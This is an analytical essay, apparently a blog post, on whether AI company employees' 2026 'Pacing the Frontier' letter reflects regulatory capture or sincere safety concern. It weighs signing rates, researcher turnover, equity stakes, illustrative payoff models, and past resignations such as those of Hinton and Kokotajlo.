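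thezvi noticed that far more than 4% of the best-known people at these companies had signed, and inferred that the organisers had concentrated on senior staff. Since senior staff tend to own the most shares, the employee version predicts the same thing, and the list cannot separate the two explanations.

Altman provided stronger evidence the next day, when he told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He also said he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials, and that pacing was "in everyone's interest". OpenAI's help with the wording supports the coalition version, which requires that someone who might profit helped the campaign. OpenAI and Anthropic also publicised the letter by endorsing it.

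A critic who attributes the letter to regulatory capture would still have to show that the companies stood to profit and that the letter would have been weaker without them, when it might well have been stronger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, called the text "softpedaling" in a critique that thezvi quotes. He objected to its cheerful opening and compared the signatories to bridge engineers who fear a collapse but start by promising better commutes.

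If OpenAI was responsible for some of this mildness, it made the letter less useful for scaring legislators into passing a barrier to entry. It also made a costly rule less likely, so an OpenAI executive who wanted to avoid strict regulation would have had good reason to prefer the softer text.

The companies had another reason to want an orderly system. Nolan reports that the Trump administration had restricted several new models over the previous two months, with few clear rules. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. A deadline under the president's June executive order on AI also fell on 1 August, and Altman was in Washington to meet officials that week, according to Financial Express.

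A chief executive in that position might support international pacing because he expects the alternative to be more sudden bans. This form of the motive version fits the events of July better than the usual one because it doesn't require a rule that excludes competitors. One weakness is that the Hugging Face attack had just given everyone at these companies a new and sincere reason for alarm.

OpenAI's behaviour that week also makes it harder to argue that the frontier companies were united against open-weight models. Microsoft organised a letter, dated 24 July, urging the government not to restrict such models. Willison reports that 235 companies signed it, and that OpenAI joined late and Anthropic did not sign. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models, but he wanted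 compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Such tests could burden open-weight developers more than others, so the capture charge is more plausible for Anthropic than for OpenAI. But the charge rests on Amodei's separate proposal, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did not ask for compulsory tests.

### Meta, the small companies and xAI

The Meta staff who signed the letter include Zhao, Dawn Song (a vice president for AI research) and Summer Yue (the director of alignment and risk). Meta releases open-weight models, so rules that favour closed ones could cost it money. If the letter was a step towards such rules, one would expect Meta's staff to have avoided it.

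Their signatures count against the claim that staff wanted to shut out open-weight competitors. They are weaker evidence against the cartel argument, because Meta competes at the frontier and could also save money if everyone slowed down. But Song's comment suggests she isn't hoping for a cartel, since she calls deliberate pacing "heavy-handed and potentially extreme" and warns against arbitrary thresholds that would stifle innovation. At least a dozen of her colleagues on the list have titles in safety or security, and their work gives them an obvious reason to worry.

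Several leaders of smaller companies signed too, including John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, and Tantum Collins and Edward Hughes, the chief executive and chief scientist of Inherent. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, added his name later. In a comment quoted by Financial Express, he supported the request but warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

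Their signatures are evidence against the idea that the letter was meant to lead to expensive audits, though people in their position might still have hoped for a delay that would let them catch up.

Mistral, Imbue and humans& each had one signatory, and all three withheld their names. Mistral is best known for open-weight models, so its signatory had little to gain from rules that hurt such models and may have had something to lose if colleagues found out. That signature is better evidence of real concern than most of those from Anthropic, but it comes from only one person.

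Nobody from xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, had signed when thezvi wrote about the letter. This is unlikely to be chance, since a company of 1,000 people signing at even Google's rate would have about 19 signatories. Fear of Musk doesn't fully explain it, because staff could sign anonymously. xAI may employ fewer people who share the worry, or the letter may hardly have circulated there. Microsoft and Amazon are far larger and had only one signatory each, which suggests that the letter spread mainly through people who knew one another.

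The lack of signatures from xAI staff does little to support the critics. Staff had a reason not to sign if they expected costly audits, but a reason to sign if they expected a delay. Nor are the missing signatures a reliable guide to the company's position, since Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter and would back Amodei's essay in September.

### What the critics said

Critics thought incumbents wanted the government to keep newer competitors out. The policy analyst Adam Thierer thought it outrageous that America's two leading AI companies were asking their government to promote worldwide limits on the entire sector, The AI Daily Brief reports. He described the proposal as a global gatekeeper for AI. An entrepreneur who posts as Suhail wanted the government to regulate only the company that releases an unsafe model.

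Thierer's description goes beyond the letter, which mentions no gatekeeper. It is reasonable as a prediction, because some body would have to operate the tools once they existed, and it could come to favour the firms it dealt with most. This prediction is a form of the effect version, and nobody can test it until governments propose something specific.

Suhail's alternative would not have addressed part of the problem that prompted the letter. OpenAI used two models in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and one was an internal prototype that the company never meant to release.

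Thierer also objected, as did the economist Christian Catalini, that China would carry on regardless, so pacing would leave the United States weaker. That may be right, and the first day's list contains nobody from a Chinese company. But this objection is hard to reconcile with the charge that pacing would capture regulation to create a profitable cartel. A rule that bound only American companies would expose Anthropic and OpenAI to Chinese competitors instead of protecting them.

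Other critics, including the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, mocked the signatories for asking the government to stop work they were doing themselves. Some people at Google DeepMind accused the signatories of virtue signalling. The signatories answered that no company can safely stop alone.

Axios compares their situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, though both would be better off cooperating. The comparison is fair, but it also applies to firms that fix prices. Each firm would like the others to charge more while it undercuts them, so a cartel needs some way to punish cheats. A government-backed system that verified a slowdown could serve that purpose too. The letter's argument about competitive pressure is consistent with both a safety agreement and a cartel. The two differ in whether the public gains when the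 companies slow down, which depends on how dangerous the race is.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, was impressed that staff from such bitter rivals had agreed on anything. He told Nolan that it was a warning people "really ought to pay attention to". Agreement between competitors is weaker evidence than he suggests, because members of a cartel would also have to agree. The commenters' disagreement about nearly everything except the need to prepare is stronger evidence.

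Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one. The AI Daily Brief summarises his case by comparing it to a weather forecast, since people prepare for a storm when there is a 50% chance of one. He also thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. His colleague Vie McCoy, who opposes stopping AI development altogether, supported the letter because it asked the government for something companies could not do by themselves.

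These replies explain why a sincere person might sign such a limited request, but not why it had to be so vague. The AI Daily Brief said the letter did not seem serious, because co-founders and chief scientists could have proposed a date or a first draft of the criteria. Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* went further and said the signatories must know that appealing to this government was futile. Neither complaint fits the usual charge of capture very well, because a company that wants protection from competitors has to ask for something definite from officials who might grant it.

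### Why a stronger letter would be a better test

In October 2025, AI safety researchers argued online about whether employees of AI companies should publicly call for much stronger action, including a ban on superintelligence. One participant doubted that even 50 employees would sign such a statement. Nine months later, more than 1,100 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* in a day, but that does not necessarily mean the sceptic was wrong.

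The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* don't show how many employees would have signed a call for a ban, because the two requests are too different. Anyone who signed a call for a ban would be opposing their employer's stated goal, and would have to believe that a ban could work. *Pacing the Frontier* asks only for preparation, so people could sign it even if they thought the present pace was safe. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signatories and that "they don't want a pause". Signatories at Anthropic and OpenAI were also agreeing with their employers. A stronger letter might have found more support in July than in October, because the Hugging Face attack had changed many people's minds in the meantime.

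Some of the signatories would go further than the letter. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon said he would press a magic button today to slow AI progress worldwide, according to The AI Daily Brief. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". Either step could cost OpenAI's shareholders a great deal. If a thousand employees signed a letter calling for one, it would be very hard to explain their signatures by the value of their shares.

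## What staff movement between companies does to the argument

The employee version of the capture explanation assumes that a signatory's wealth depends on her current employer. But AI researchers often leave for a direct competitor and keep shares in the company they left. Those who do have less reason to want a rule that helps only their current employer, and perhaps more reason to want one that protects all the leading companies from everyone else.

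### How often researchers move

Using LinkedIn profiles, the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) found that 80% of new employees at Anthropic were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta as a whole. If people left at a steady rate, Anthropic lost about 11% of these recruits each year and OpenAI about 18%. SignalFire (2026) puts annual turnover among engineers at large technology companies at about 9%, but that includes long-serving staff, who tend to leave less often.

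Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1, which SignalFire thought was partly because DeepMind had a larger and longer-serving team to recruit from.

More recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracked 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 for every one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta three. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in spring 2023 to about two in the third quarter of 2026.

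These ratios make fast-growing companies look more stable than they are, because a company that doubles in size will hire far more people than it loses even if many leave. A rough correction is possible:

**yearly growth ÷ (hires per departure − 1) = departures as a share of staff at the start of the year**

Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff have grown by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic since 2022. If those rates held in 2025, OpenAI's departures equaled about 21% of its research staff at the start of the year, and Anthropic's about 7%.

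Many of those who leave join a direct competitor. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. People also often move in and out of start-ups. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, two co-founders of Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI in January 2026, as Outlook Business' *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab Takes Talent Hit* reported. By August the company had lost four co-founders within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). The fourth, Lilian Weng, was reportedly returning to OpenAI too.

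The retention figures for Anthropic may already be out of date. Its workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by the end of September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. So at least 82% of its staff had been there for less than two years, and nobody yet knows how long they will stay. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei was worried about new recruits coming for the money instead of the mission.

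California law makes these moves easier. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that bar people from their trade or profession, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. A researcher in San Francisco can therefore leave OpenAI on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday. Since 2024 the ban has also covered agreements signed in other states.

Fortune (2025) nonetheless listed "strict noncompetes" among the methods AI companies use to keep researchers. English courts, unlike California's, enforce such clauses if the terms are reasonable, so some of DeepMind's London staff may have to wait before joining a competitor. In California, employers can still sue over trade secrets. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, and Apple is suing OpenAI for allegedly extracting confidential information from job candidates.

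### What researchers keep when they leave

AI companies pay researchers partly in shares, or in options to buy shares at a fixed price. Employees earn the right to these in stages, a process called vesting. American start-ups commonly spread vesting over four years and give nothing to people who leave within the first year. Someone who resigns loses whatever has not vested but can usually keep the rest, though she may have to use her options to buy the shares within a set period.

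On 30 June 2026, Anthropic's outstanding options were worth about $98 billion more than it would cost to exercise them. About $50 billion of that unrealized gain came from options that had already vested, so employees could keep roughly half of the total if they resigned. The company's filing does not show how the gain was divided among employees.

Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so AI companies arrange tender offers, in which investors buy shares from staff at a set price. The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion* describes one that valued Anthropic at about $350 billion and was open to current and former employees who had worked there for at least 12 months. OpenAI held a $6.6 billion sale in 2025.

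Anthropic's share sale closed in April 2026 at $25.91 a share and came to about $4.7 billion, slightly less than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors were reportedly ready to spend. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* cites an assumed price of $74 for the planned flotation, nearly three times as much. Anyone who sold everything in April would have had no shares for a rule to protect when the July letter appeared, but those who kept their shares had a good deal at stake. They might also have to hold some of them for a while, because the filing would let eligible staff and former staff sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company published its 2026 results.

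### Signatories who changed employers

John Schulman is listed first among the signatories of the July 2026 letter. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left for Anthropic in August 2024, stayed about six months and is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines. His holdings are not public. After nearly nine years at OpenAI he may well own shares in it, but he probably left Anthropic too soon for much equity to vest.

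A rule that favoured closed-model companies might raise the value of any OpenAI shares Schulman kept but hurt his current employer, Thinking Machines. *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) counts him among researchers at "openish companies". Thinking Machines also raised about $2 billion in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that promised to fund opponents of "misguided" regulation. Signing was therefore riskier for Schulman than for an executive at Anthropic, which had endorsed the letter.

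In the comment that akrolsmir copied, Schulman wrote that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate "voluntarily, even before the USG gets involved". This would be an odd request from someone who wanted to shut out competitors, because a voluntary arrangement cannot bind companies that don't join. Like a cartel, though, it could still benefit its members if they agreed to spend less on training.

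Dawn Song is a better test, because she signed safety statements before and after her interests changed. In 2023 she signed the one-sentence statement about extinction as a professor at Berkeley. In July 2026 she signed *Pacing the Frontier* as a vice president at Meta. Her pay at Meta cannot explain the first signature, and the second suggests that she stayed concerned after joining a company that had built its AI strategy on open-weight models. However, the two requests were different, and neither would have required much sacrifice from her.

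Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, joined from OpenAI in 2025. If he kept his OpenAI shares, he could gain from OpenAI's success as well as Meta's. In his comment on the letter, he warned of "unprecedented social and safety risks" and did not mention rules or competitors. The employee version requires classifying signatories by employer, which is difficult with people like Zhao because the list gives only their latest employer.

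### What a rule would be worth to one researcher

An example can show how much difference movement makes. All the sums in it are invented.

Suppose a researcher at company A owns $4 million of vested shares and will receive another $4 million if she stays for two more years. Company B, a leading rival, would give her $6 million of shares to join. A proposed rule would raise the value of A's shares by 5% and lower B's by 5%, and B's offer would shrink in proportion.

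If she is certain to stay, the rule is worth 5% of $8 million to her, or $400,000. If she moves to B, she gains $200,000 on her vested shares in A and loses $300,000 on B's offer, so the rule costs her $100,000. With a 30% chance of moving, her expected gain is:

**70% × $400,000 − 30% × $100,000 = $250,000**

The 30% chance of moving is close to the proportion of OpenAI's recruits who left within two years. It is probably too high for most researchers, because many who leave don't join a leading rival. Even at 30%, the researcher keeps more than half of her original motive to help A. She would have nothing to gain only if the chance reached 80%. Staff movement therefore weakens the ordinary employee version of the argument but doesn't refute it.

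Now suppose the rule protects all the leading companies against start-ups and open-weight developers, so that A's and B's shares both rise by 5%. If she stays, she gains $400,000 as before. If she moves, she gains $200,000 on her old shares and $300,000 on the new ones. With the same 30% chance of moving, her expected gain is $430,000, slightly more than if she were certain to stay.

Shares in a former employer widen the gap between the two rules. In the last column of the table, she also owns $5 million of vested shares in company C, another leading company where she used to work.

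| Rule and plans (illustrative) | Owns shares only in A | Also owns $5 million in C |
|---|---|---|
| Helps A against other leading companies; certain to stay | $400,000 | $150,000 |
| Helps A against other leading companies; 30% chance of joining B | $250,000 | $0 |
| Protects all leading companies; certain to stay | $400,000 | $650,000 |
| Protects all leading companies; 30% chance of joining B | $430,000 | $680,000 |

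A researcher who has worked at two leading companies and may soon join a third could have no financial reason to help her employer against its main rivals, but a strong one to help all the leading companies against outsiders.

The example probably exaggerates the effect of moving, because companies often set share grants by dollar value. If the rule changed B's share price before she joined, B could adjust the number of shares and still give her $6 million. Her expected gain would then be $340,000 under either rule.

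The free-rider problem remains in all of these cases. If her signature raises the rule's chance of adoption by one in 100,000, signing is worth at most $6.80 to her.

### Who counts as an outsider

Staff movement therefore strengthens one form of the employee version, in which staff want to protect the leading companies as a group. Axios compares frontier AI to a "single, tightly connected ecosystem", whose companies compete for customers but also invest in one another, buy one another's services and use the same cloud providers. If staff also expect to work for several of these companies, a common interest in protecting them could explain why employees of rivals would sign the same letter.

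Many researchers leave the leading companies altogether. In August 2026, a month after signing the economists' letter, DeepMind's chief scientist Jeff Dean left with three senior colleagues to found the start-up Discovery Loop. If he hoped the letter would lead to a barrier against new companies, that barrier would have worked against his own. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, also left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which investors valued at $5.1 billion after its first funding round.

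Suppose the researcher in the example instead has a 30% chance of joining a start-up that the protective rule would hurt, on the same terms that B offered. Her expected gain from the rule falls from $430,000 to $250,000. Researchers who plan to found a company may well lose more from the rule than they gain. The group version therefore fits people who expect to move among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google better than it fits those who want to start their own companies.

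Researchers may also share an interest as workers. According to Axios, some worry that they will lose bargaining power as AI systems take over more of the work of building new models. *Pacing the Frontier* is about that kind of automation, so a cynic could compare its signatories to workers who seek occupational licensing to protect their wages. This explanation could apply even if no rule favoured any company and the signatories owned no shares.

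The argument works less well for people who own a lot of shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi treats recursive self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. A slowdown could therefore protect an engineer's salary but reduce the value of her shares. Which effect is larger would depend on how long she expects her skills to stay scarce and whether her company's rivals also have to slow down.

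### Why five companies are not five independent witnesses

*Pacing the Frontier* has signatories from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Thinking Machines and several smaller firms. Many of these organisations' employees have worked together before, so their agreement may be less independent than it looks.

The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, lists the companies that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind recruit from. Google and Meta are the top two sources for both Anthropic and OpenAI. All six companies on Anthropic's list also appear on OpenAI's, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon appear on all three.

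*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a 2023 OpenAI paper, had ten authors, and at least six of them signed the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Leo Gao signed as an OpenAI employee. Steven Bills, Dan Mossing, Jan Leike and William Saunders signed as employees of Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence signed a little later. Counting employers would show agreement at three companies, but all six had worked on the same project at OpenAI three years earlier.

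A standard formula shows how much such overlap can matter. If *n* sources are all correlated with one another to the same degree *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, together they are worth this many independent sources:

**n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)**

Five companies count as about 2.8 independent ones if the correlation is 0.2, and only about 1.7 if it is 0.5. These values are only illustrations, because nobody has measured the actual correlation for AI companies.

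A reader might think it 50% likely that frontier AI is becoming dangerously hard to control, and that concern among one company's staff is 1.5 times as probable if this is true as if it is false. Concern at five independent companies would then give her a likelihood ratio of 1.5 to the fifth power, about 7.6, and raise her confidence to 88%. If the five companies were worth only 1.7 independent ones, the ratio would be about 2 and her confidence would rise only to about two-thirds.

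Overlap does less to weaken the case that the signatories are sincere. An engineer who came to fear AI after long talks with a friend at OpenAI may fully believe the warning she signs. Her signature would still be evidence against the claim that she signed for profit, though it adds little to her friend's judgment about the danger. Her sincerity is in doubt only if she signed to please the friend.

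Agreement can also arise because people have seen the same evidence. Frazier points out that researchers inside the companies use models that are months ahead of those available to the public. Someone who has worked at three companies can also compare how each handles safety, so her opinion carries more weight than that of a colleague who has known only one. The signature of someone like Schulman therefore deserves extra weight for his experience, but it shouldn't be counted as separate testimony from every company that has employed him.

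Movement also affects how to read the signing rates. When a worried researcher leaves DeepMind for Anthropic, Anthropic's rate rises and DeepMind's falls, though nobody has changed their mind. Anthropic's higher rate in July could partly reflect years of such moves.

### When researchers put pressure on their employers

Staff can influence which rules company leaders support, although critics usually assume that leaders decide and staff go along. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, October 2026) reported that a small group of elite researchers was changing policy at OpenAI and other companies. The best of them are very scarce, and some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives had to take safety seriously and embrace regulation if they wanted to keep top researchers.

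Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. The company had recently supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill requiring independent audits. Its president, Greg Brockman, had also dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had publicly criticised. Researchers at Anthropic complicated that company's attempt to reach an agreement with the Pentagon.

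If these accounts are accurate, they count against the motive version. A company may support a rule that lowers its profits because opposing the rule would cost it even more in lost staff. The condition for gaining from a rule then needs another item:

**profit protected from rivals + value of staff who would otherwise leave > compliance cost + revenue lost to delay**

Unlike the other items, the value of the staff is something a company can obtain by endorsing a bill, whether or not the bill passes. A company that endorsed a bill for this reason would have little reason to spend money on getting it passed. OpenAI's late support for the California bill fits this explanation, but it would also make sense if OpenAI expected the bill to pass anyway and wanted a say in how the state applied it.

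Curi's sources give reasons for caution about employees' claims that they changed OpenAI's policy. Those employees have an obvious reason to believe they did. An OpenAI spokesperson said the progress of the company's own technology drives its positions, and people close to the companies told Curi that executives had adapted to a political backlash. Many executives now regard some regulation as inevitable and try to make it as favourable as possible. That supports the form of the motive version in which companies seek the mildest rule available.

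The researchers' power also has limits. The day before Curi's article appeared, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi saw this as a sign that the company would tolerate only limited dissent, though the stated reason was a breach of trust.

Anthropic also plans to give its staff a little formal power. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), employees other than the co-founders will receive a special class of shares with votes on certain limited matters and no claim on profits. thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body of outside trustees who will choose most of the directors. But the founders will jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, so the employees' influence will still depend mainly on how much the company fears losing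 them.

Bargaining power makes the employee version more plausible for a few people. Suppose a star researcher owns $200 million of shares and a rule would raise their value by 5%, or $10 million. If her threat to resign made her employer fight for the rule, and this raised its chance of passing by one percentage point, the threat would be worth $100,000 to her, so the free-rider problem would hardly apply. It would still apply to most of the people who signed in July, who can change employers easily but are easier to replace.

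Being able to move to another company gives a researcher leverage over her employer. She could use it to protect the value of her shares or to demand rules that cost the company money, so critics need to know what she asked for before they can say which she was doing.

### The letter that nine in ten OpenAI employees signed

OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave once before. On 17 November 2023 the company's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, about 700 of some 770 employees had signed a letter in which they threatened to follow him to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman was back as chief executive within a week.

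That is a signing rate of about 91%. On the first evening of *Pacing the Frontier*, OpenAI's rate was 3.3%. Even if OpenAI had only half the staff that LinkedIn lists, the rate would be under 7%.

The financial stakes in 2023 were immediate and clear. Employees were about to sell shares in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. If hundreds of colleagues left, the remaining shares might be worth very little. In 2026, a signatory who wanted to get richer had to hope that an unspecified set of tools would lead to a rule, that the rule would favour OpenAI, and that the share price would rise as a result.

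If most OpenAI staff had thought the July letter would protect their wealth as clearly as Altman's return would, far more of them should have signed it. The comparison is some evidence against the employee version, but much else had changed. In 2023 the company was small enough for people to notice whose name was missing. The 2023 letter made a specific demand of a board that could meet it within hours, and Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone who left. Many employees also admired Altman or thought the board had treated him unfairly. In 2026 the workforce was over ten times larger, and the request went to a government that might take years to act.

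The 2023 letter also weakens the free-rider defence of the July signatories, since nine in ten OpenAI employees signed it when their shares were at risk. Loyalty may have motivated them as well as self-interest, but staff can clearly act together when the benefit is large and their colleagues are watching. A small or uncertain financial benefit explains the low signing rate in 2026 more easily than free-riding alone.

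OpenAI's board never gave safety as its reason for dismissing Altman in 2023, so employees could support him without rejecting the board's concerns. Their support therefore doesn't show that they chose their shares over safety, even though several board members were known for their concern about AI risk.

The neuron paper had ten authors, who signed at different rates from their colleagues. Nine were still at OpenAI in November 2023, and only five of those nine appear to have signed the letter for Altman, compared with the eight expected from the company's overall rate. At least six of the ten signed *Pacing the Frontier*, many times the rate at any of their employers. If money were the main reason for signing, they should have been more willing to sign the first letter than the second. However, ten people are a small group, and somebody first singled them out because so few had signed in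 2023.

The OpenAI employees who signed the 2023 letter threatened to resign unless their demands were met, which would have left the company with almost no staff. *Pacing the Frontier* made no such threat, although competitors would gladly have hired many of its signatories.

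## People who resigned, and people who warned before the companies existed

The engineers who signed *Pacing the Frontier* kept their jobs and their shares. But a few researchers have left AI companies to warn the public about them, and some expected to lose a lot of money by doing so. Several heads of AI companies described the danger before they had a company to protect. Alexander uses both groups to argue that the warnings cannot be about profit.

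### When a resignation is good evidence

A costly signal is an act that requires a large sacrifice from someone who does not hold the belief it expresses. The economist Michael Spence gave the idea its standard form in a 1973 paper on why employers value degrees. In his model, a degree teaches nothing useful, but less able people find it harder to get one, so employers can treat it as a sign of ability.

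Resigning can reveal sincerity in a similar way. A researcher who quits gives up money and gains some outside rewards, such as a new salary, speaking fees or fame. If she believes her own warning, she also values acting on it. Her resignation distinguishes her from someone who doesn't believe it only if:

**outside rewards < money given up < outside rewards + value of acting on the belief**

Suppose an employee would lose $2 million of shares by resigning and could earn an extra $500,000 from advocacy (the figures are invented). She will leave only if acting on her belief that AI is dangerous is worth more than $1.5 million to her. If she can keep the shares and gives up $300,000 of salary, she comes out $200,000 ahead, and someone with no fear of AI might resign too.

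If resigning means giving up her shares, a sincere researcher might have a 5% chance of resigning and an insincere one a 0.5% chance. A resignation would then have a likelihood ratio of 10 and raise a reader's confidence in her sincerity from 50% to 91%. If she keeps her shares, the insincere researcher's chance might be 3%. With the sincere researcher's chance still at 5%, the reader's confidence would rise only to 63%.

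Many real departures are closer to the second case. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, pointed out that researchers who left Google over safety did so after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. Others had work waiting. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and later wrote that "we may not survive this", according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit that works on making AI systems do what people intend, so his career has depended on concern about the problem. A pay cut is a smaller sacrifice than a lost fortune, but neither case suggests bad faith, since nonprofits usually pay far less than frontier companies.

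Some resignations have little to do with catastrophe. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) groups several from that February. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, wrote that "the world is in peril" but did not say exactly why he was leaving.

### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton joined Google in 2013, when it bought his start-up, and resigned in the spring of 2023, at 75. He said he left so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, which he thought had acted responsibly. He also admitted that he was getting too old for detailed technical work.

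Alexander mentions that Hinton quit Google, but then writes that neither Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio "was affiliated with a major AI company". For Hinton this has been true only since 2023. He spent ten years at Google, which has owned DeepMind since 2014, so he is a former insider, unlike a professor who never worked for a frontier company.

His resignation is a fairly weak costly signal. He gave up a salary near the end of his career and could keep any vested shares. At a conference that week, he said he would also keep his investment in Cohere, a start-up that builds language models.

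His actions since then are more informative. In 2024 he supported Senate Bill 1047, a California safety bill that Google opposed. He has also argued against releasing the parameters of powerful models, a position that would suit companies that keep theirs private, so his record does not count against the effect version.

### Daniel Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted its leaders to handle highly capable AI responsibly. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Willison, had seen the agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. She wrote that it forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity.

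Kokotajlo refused. Asked in simeon_c's forum thread what this had cost him, he replied that the equity "probably would have been about 85% of my family's net worth at least". Asked to clarify, he confirmed that the family had about $15 left for every $85 he had given up. Alexander puts the loss at up to $2 million. Kokotajlo said he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in future, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say.

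In the end he seems to have lost nothing. After Piper's report in Vox, Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the provision and that he hadn't known about it, according to Getahun. Gizmodo noted that this was hard to reconcile with documents containing such provisions, some of which Altman had reportedly signed. OpenAI then wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. It also promised to drop the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers, Quartz reported.

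The reversal does not weaken the signal, which depends on the loss he expected when he refused. Even if he thought OpenAI had an even chance of backing down, his expected loss was $1 million. If he still owns the shares, they have probably risen a great deal. OpenAI's valuation rose more than 14-fold, from about $86 billion in the 2023 share sale to $1.25 trillion in November 2026, though new share issues will have reduced each holder's portion.

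The forum discussion also shows how such a signal could weaken. simeon_c wanted donors to repay some of Kokotajlo's loss, partly to encourage others to do the same as him. If researchers came to expect repayment, refusing to sign would cost them less and prove less. Another user argued that nobody who had signed such an agreement should lead AI safety work, and that Kokotajlo had a decent chance of leading it. He later founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. But he could not have relied on any of this, and he told the forum that he was "a bit scared of media attention".

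### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former staff of OpenAI, and two of Google DeepMind. Eight were former employees, and four were current OpenAI employees who withheld their names. The only current employee to sign by name was Neel Nanda of DeepMind, who had earlier worked at Anthropic.

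In July 2026, when OpenAI endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, only 18% of its signatories were anonymous. Four people are too few for a reliable comparison, but they had reason to be careful, because OpenAI had recently dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, the complaints against him included telling outsiders that advanced AI would probably become a government project.

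The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism over risks, create an anonymous way to raise concerns, support open criticism, and not punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. They did not ask for a law, and none of these measures would keep a start-up out of the market. The measures would mostly expose the leading companies to more criticism, and the signatories accused those companies of having "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". People who hoped to enrich OpenAI through regulation would be unlikely to write such a letter, so it counts against the employee version.

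Signing was less risky for the former OpenAI staff than it would have been a month earlier, because the company had withdrawn its threat to their equity 12 days before. They could still have feared exclusion from future share sales. Signing did not have to end a career in the industry, however. William Saunders, one of the former employees, was working at Anthropic when he signed the July 2026 letter.

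### Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly, and that both were "gambling with our lives". He told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that no shares vested before six. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) says that some reports said he was there for six weeks. Four months is more likely, because it fits his statement that he left two months too early to receive any equity.

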